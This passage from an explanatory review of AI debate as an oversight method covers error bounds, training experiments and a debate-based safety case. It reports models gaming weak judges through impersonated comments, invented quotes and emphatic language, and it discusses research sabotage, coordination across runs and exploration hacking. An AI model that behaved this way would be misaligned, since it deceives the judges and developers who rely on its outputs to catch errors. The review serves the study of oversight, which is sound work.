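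Bob can't list every question he would overrule because the list would be far too long. The post's solution, which resembles cross-examination, is to save a copy of Bob near the start and ask that copy whether to overrule each question that comes up. Random test questions show whether the copy overrules too many. But this means Bob has to work out his objections before he knows where the debate will go.

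Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose answers nobody knows. According to the reply, researchers could have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of the questions. They could also raise ε until the method stops producing useful work, then lower it a little. This second approach sets ε by whether the method remains useful, so the chosen value may not be safe.

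### Questions on which experts disagree

Spending more on experts helps only if experts can get the answer right. Bowkis and colleagues argue that for many questions in alignment research, experts can't do so reliably. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. They are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Fuzziness alone does little harm. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes something one.

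Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Most leading physicists would have said it existed, however many were surveyed. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Scientists often correct errors by building on a mistaken idea until it fails. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

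Splitting up a safety assessment produces some questions with clear answers, such as whether an experiment's code ran correctly. But experts may still disagree about how relevant the experiment is to the new model, and a mistake about its relevance can invalidate every assessment that cites the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods assume one person can answer each question clearly and correctly.

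AI systems may also make errors that no human colleague would make, so reviewers won't know to look for them. For instance, an AI agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so that the model being tested can learn the test's purpose from the filename.

Bowkis and colleagues concede that decomposition can still help if the parts are easier to judge. How much easier they need to be depends on the method. Suppose people are right 60% of the time about a whole assessment and 90% of the time about each of its ten parts. If the result is right only when all ten judgments are right, and the judgments are independent, it will be right about 35% of the time, which is worse than judging the whole. A debate that ends with a judgment on just one part could do much better than 60%, unless the debaters can steer it to a part that people usually get wrong.

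To test whether the parts are easier, Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that specialists can judge well and other people can't. Researchers could treat the specialists' verdicts as the truth and measure how much a method improves non-specialists' judgments.

### Counting human mistakes in the guarantee

Most theorems about debate treat the judge's answers as correct. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that each claim is true or false independently of what anyone thinks, and that the person checking it may make mistakes. A single AI system defends the claim, and the person checks one detail at a time. Two numbers describe each check:

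- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly.

A false claim is certain to be caught only if the person carries out the check correctly and the check exposes the falsehood, which has a probability of at least *c*(1 − *q*). The chance that a false claim passes is therefore at most

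1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

This assumes the worst case, in which every botched check lets a false claim through. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check. Otherwise they keep checking until the chances of a false claim passing each check, multiplied together, fall to the highest risk they will accept, such as 5%, and then they accept the claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim then has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, whatever the AI says and even if the rounds aren't independent.

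In the worst case, a true claim is rejected whenever a check goes wrong. Its chance of acceptance is therefore at least *c* times the chance that the AI responds adequately, multiplied across all the checks. Adding more checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

Zhang and colleagues' running example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. Suppose there are 20 requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and the organiser repeatedly picks one at random to check. If exactly one requirement fails, a correct check misses it 95% of the time, so *q* is 0.95. With a 5% limit on false acceptance and an AI that always answers adequately, the formulas give these results:

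| How good the check is | How often the person does it correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the error 95% of the time | 98% | 60 | 30% |
| Misses the error 95% of the time | 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| Misses the error 50% of the time | 98% | 5 | 90% |

A person who is right 98% of the time is reliable enough for five strong checks but not for 60 weak ones. In this small example, the organiser would do better to check all 20 requirements once. A schedule with a conflict would then pass at most 2% of the time, and one without a conflict would pass at least 67% of the time.

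Several small checks can also be more reliable than one large check. To verify that multiplying two tables of numbers gives a third, a person could redo the whole multiplication or use a quick random test that misses a wrong result at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person would redo the multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong result. Five quick tests take the same total effort, reduce that chance to 3.3%, and still accept a correct result at least 91% of the time. But this advantage depends on how difficult the full multiplication is. If it is half as demanding as they assumed, redoing it also meets both of their targets.

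The values of *c* in these examples are illustrative. Replacing them with an average measured in an experiment wouldn't be enough, because the guarantee requires *c* to hold for every check and every response the AI might give, including responses designed to confuse. If people always misread one kind of entry in a schedule, *c* for that check is zero, and passing it adds no evidence. The model also excludes claims with no definite truth value, so the guarantee doesn't cover a leaf claim about whether a quieter tram line is worth the money.

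## What have experiments with trained models shown?

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people can give, so researchers usually have a language model judge the training debates. In most of these experiments, the judge also reads the whole exchange. The experiments show how debaters behave when they learn from an imperfect judge. But only the small study by Guan and Hou had debaters narrow their dispute through a tree of claims to a single leaf, so the other experiments can't show whether settling one leaf claim is a good substitute for judging a whole answer.

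Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to debate against itself about short stories. The judge could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater gave two speeches defending an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy, but training a single consultant to persuade the judge did not. The debaters had better information than the judge because the story was hidden from the judge, whereas the systems that developers worry about would have greater ability. Later experiments therefore show the judge and the debaters the same problem.

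### Training against a judge that can be fooled

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition mathematics without using the right answers. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which works like training by human feedback except that a model gives the ratings. Each debate had three steps:

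1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, who is the same model with different instructions, writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.

Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob got the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. The debaters were a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training and could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

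The baseline had no Bob, and the judge scored only Alice's solution. To get an upper limit, Kenton and colleagues also trained a model using a program that compared each final answer with the correct one.

| What decides Alice's reward | Her highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| A program that knows the right answers | 77.3% |

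Adding Bob recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the baseline and the upper limit, or about 45%. This gain is small, but Bob also kept Alice's accuracy close to its peak as training continued. Without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. Preventing that decline matters more than the gain because, on a task with no known answers, a developer couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and so couldn't tell when to stop training.

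The baseline model learned to hack the judge. It inserted fake comments from the judge or Bob into its solutions in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete, and in almost all cases by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob in the debate, Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but she didn't learn to impersonate anyone.

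Laying out the steps of a solution didn't protect the judge. When Kenton and colleagues had Alice write her solution in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower than the baseline and then fell quickly. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics. Numbered steps also help a judge only if someone checks them, and this version had no critic to look for the bad one.

Even with Bob, the judge's task was less local than it looks, because the judge ruled on Alice's final answer and not on her reasoning. If Bob shows that step 4 is invalid, the answer may still be right, and the judge may then have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of the advantage that debate has in theory, where one faulty step can settle the dispute.

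### The critic hacked the judge too

In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed during training. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising Bob for every word beyond a limit of 50, 100 or 150, while letting him reason privately for as long as he liked. With the 150-word limit, Bob used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

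A word limit restricts good critiques as well as bad ones. If a subtle error takes 300 words to explain, a critic with 150 words can't expose it, and Alice has no reason to avoid errors of that kind. The limit could do much more harm in a review of a long research project than it does with competition problems, which have fairly short solutions.

Bob's instructions made little difference to what he learned. One version told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, and the other told him to make the strongest case against Alice. He became equally hostile under both, since he received more reward whenever the judge ruled against her. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but later he rarely did. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others quibbled about the problem's wording, such as whether a number could be complex.

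In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the honesty of Bob, the critic, doesn't matter in itself, because a developer keeps only Alice's first response after training. Bob's job is to attack her solution as hard as he can, even by lying, so that she learns to write solutions that survive. He has the advantage of seeing her solution first, whereas she has to prepare for any attack. But they were disappointed by his silly attempts to win with capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws, and want future work to reduce them. Their argument also applies only when debate is used for training. If a developer used the same debate to check a finished answer, Bob could get a correct answer rejected by lying.

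Bob could recognise more errors than he could get the judge to accept. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob with the right answers. Bob learned well when he only had to say whether a solution was correct, but he improved slowly when his reward depended on persuading the judge of the true verdict, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to persuade. OpenAI's 2022 critique experiments found a similar gap between the flaws a model detects and the flaws it can explain.

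### A weaker judge and a dishonest debater

Kenton and colleagues tested a wider gap in ability by stopping the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then solve hardly any problems by itself, and Alice hacked it faster. Adding Bob slowed the decline, and letting Alice reply to him slowed it further. With her reply, accuracy came close to what the ordinary judge had achieved with a critique alone, though the ordinary judge itself gained nothing from her reply.

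In these debates, Bob learned to bluff, for example by inventing quotes from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, she used capitals and accusations, but her reply seemed to bring the judge back to the mathematics. A local check could catch a fabricated quote, since anyone can compare it with the solution, but the rules didn't require the judge to make that comparison.

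Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong final answers. At first she mostly followed the instruction, and sometimes mentioned it in her solution. As training continued, she stopped following it and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without Bob, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model that follows an instruction to be wrong differs from one that has learned a harmful goal and hides it.

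### Does the critic have to learn as well?

Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues, who trained two debaters, a proposer and a critic, built on the open model Qwen3-30B. The debaters worked on an easier set of mathematics problems, and a weaker model read their exchange and judged it. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. They again compared debate with a proposer that had no critic and with training on the right answers. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

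Alice can improve even while the judge gets worse, because training responds to differences in reward and favours right answers as long as they earn more than wrong ones. Suppose a hostile critic reduces the judge's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 30% and of wrong answers from 40% to 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but a right answer still earns three times as much reward, on average, as a wrong one.

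Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested how much the critic's own learning adds, without training anything. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or more than 50,000 texts per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge, reading each exchange and estimating the chance that the solution was correct. The researchers then calculated how accurate the proposer would be if it drew several solutions at random and kept the one that did best with the judge. This method, called best-of-N, imitates some of the pressure of training. With ten draws, the solution the judge ranks highest of the 50 has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a single draw.

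The tasks were programming problems, formal proofs in Lean and puzzles that require working out the rule that transforms one grid into another. The baseline was a judge that saw only the solution. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions this judge rated highest made accuracy fall. Adding a critique reversed the fall, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on the grid puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference on any task.

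This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiments. In preliminary runs there, Alice did no better with a critic that wasn't trained alongside her than with no critic. One possible explanation is that Alice has much longer to adapt to a fixed critic during real training. If a model uses a trick once in 1,000 attempts, there is only a 5% chance of seeing it in 50 solutions, but reinforcement learning can turn the trick into a habit once it has been rewarded. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect habits that carry over from one question to another. To save money, it also had the debaters write without private reasoning. As a result, critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt them.

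### Which judges can use a critic?

A critic can help only if the judge makes good use of the critique. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models in which the debaters were stronger than the judge. They didn't train the models. A proposer solved a programming problem or grid puzzle, and a critic, a copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed. After two rounds of arguments, the judge read everything and said whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Their later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics, for a total of eight comparisons.

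Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is right 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Debaters, then judge | Solution alone | Solution and its author's defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
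| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
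| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes because debate clearly beat the author's defence in five of the eight rows. But in mathematics, part of this gain comes from a poor baseline, since all three judges did worse after hearing the author's defence than after seeing the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge did just as well without any debate. The programming result for the larger Qwen models also depends on the prompt. When the judge was given simpler instructions, debate's lead fell from 14 percentage points to 7 because the judge did better in the baseline.

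Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate works above a certain level of ability, provided that the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. The weakest judges summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it. For the gpt-oss judge, a critique mostly took the place of checking. In a review of correct verdicts on programming problems, this judge had done some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one.

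The more capable judges also relied heavily on the critic. On programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (roughly how often it recognised what was right or wrong) was 0.875 when the critic was correct and 0.466 when the critic was mistaken. Critics are more often mistaken on hard questions, which explains some of the difference. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the judge simply approving the critic's better judgment. Their judge and critic always came from the same family of models, so they may have missed the same errors. This kind of judge would offer little protection against a deceptive critic.

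Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an opponent, and that the method was more like a grader with extra structure. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates weren't adversarial and hoped to train debaters under both adversarial and non-adversarial rules. Rebuttals made almost no difference in their debates, as one would expect if the judge mainly adopts the critic's first verdict.

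Results can also differ between capable judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped their human participants, and they ran the same kind of debate with models as judges. In one version, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. The fall could be due to chance.

### Narrowing a disagreement to its crux

Models that disagree can also cooperate to find out why. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the source of a disagreement its crux, which may be a disputed premise, reasoning step or subquestion. In each turn, each model reads the other's last argument, identifies the crux, reconsiders its confidence, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The models stop when they agree or after five turns. The judge then reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

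The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science, on which two models had disagreed and one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, could answer only about 20% of the questions themselves. In the comparison debates, each model had to defend its first answer to the end.

| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
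|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Both models explain their answers separately | 57.0% |
| Models try to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

After a debate, the judge did about as well as random choice between the two answers. Resolving the disagreement was clearly better, but always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The judge couldn't know in advance which model was better, but the comparison suggests that the discussion did little more than get the weaker model to agree with the stronger one.

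The method seems close to recursive oversight in that it reduces a large disagreement to a small one, but the models settled the crux themselves. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the GPT-4o-mini judge chose the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so it was accepting a consensus rather than checking a leaf claim. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are trying to be truthful, and warn that two models may agree on a wrong answer. With more capable judges and the GPT-4o and Claude pair, debate did slightly better than resolution, perhaps because these judges could learn something from the models' disagreement.

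Jiang and colleagues didn't try a combination that might test local checking properly. In it, the models would narrow their disagreement to a crux without settling it, and the judge would then rule on the crux alone.

### The experiment that went down a tree

In the prover-estimator debates that Guan and Hou trained, the dispute did recurse. The prover claimed that an answer to a reading-comprehension question was right, and the debate narrowed this to a simple leaf claim. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the leaf claim by checking it several times and taking a majority vote. Both debaters started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and the baseline was the same pair without training.

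Training changed very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model remained almost flat. Larger versions, with three and eight billion parameters, showed no steady improvement either. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

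Guan and Hou call these outcomes degenerate strategies and attribute them to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way such models learn. Their measurements fit a simpler explanation: the prover had hardly learned any strategy. It received an update only once every five iterations, so at most 20 in a run of 100. If the prover couldn't yet split a claim sensibly, the experiment didn't test whether good splits would win.

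Guan and Hou also changed the rewards. The original protocol tests most of the estimator's probabilities only for consistency, but they trained the estimator directly to match the judge's labels on subclaims, using the Brier score. They also rewarded the prover for correct final answers. If the training had succeeded, nobody could have told whether the debate's own incentives or the extra supervision was responsible. Since it failed even with that help, the experiment shows that the method needs models with more basic skill, and probably more reliable labels than a noisy judge can provide.

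The trees were also too shallow, and the splits too incoherent, to test the theorem about prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou recommend first training an estimator on clean subclaims, then training the prover and estimator together, and testing obfuscated arguments only once that works. Their eight-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations, so a proper test would need considerably more computing power than they had.

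### What a debate-based safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate training. In their example, an AI company uses an agent to do research on AI, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The argument has four main claims:

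1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, so that neither side could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during use, because the company keeps training the agent through debate.
4. The remaining errors aren't enough to cause unacceptable harm.

The last claim limits the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can't do great damage. Buhl and colleagues imagine the agent working for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends out a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The paper has to pass several debates before anyone uses it.

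Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.5% of them are bad, an average of five per run. If successful sabotage takes 20 bad actions, a typical run is safe. But the same rate allows 500 bad actions over 100 runs, and an agent that could concentrate them in one run would have far more than it needs. The argument therefore also requires that runs can't coordinate with each other. It doesn't cover settings where a single action could be catastrophic.

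The training experiments bear mainly on the first two claims. To see whether training had settled, Kenton and colleagues had earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob debate each other. After about 40% of training, neither side improved consistently, and they didn't seem to be cycling through strategies. This suggests that training can reach a stable point, but a better one may exist. Buhl and colleagues are most worried about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They don't know how to rule this out. Kenton and colleagues told some agents to give wrong answers, and those agents soon stopped doing so, but they weren't trying to resist training.

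The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Alice stayed accurate, which fits Buhl and colleagues' definition of honesty as giving correct answers. But the claim also requires a judge without large systematic errors, and length, emphasis and invented quotes could sway the DeepMind judge. The claim further requires that debates along single paths give nearly the same results as judging the whole tree. None of the mathematics debates had such paths. Guan and Hou's debates did, but their models were too weak to test this requirement.

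The third claim depends on debate training remaining safe for a long time, because continued training keeps up the pressure on the judge. The steady accuracy in the DeepMind runs is encouraging, since the baseline's accuracy fell under the same pressure. But the runs used one kind of problem throughout. An agent doing research would keep meeting new kinds of questions, and Buhl and colleagues expect each to involve 5 to 15 days of human work. There would be no answer key to show when accuracy starts to fall.
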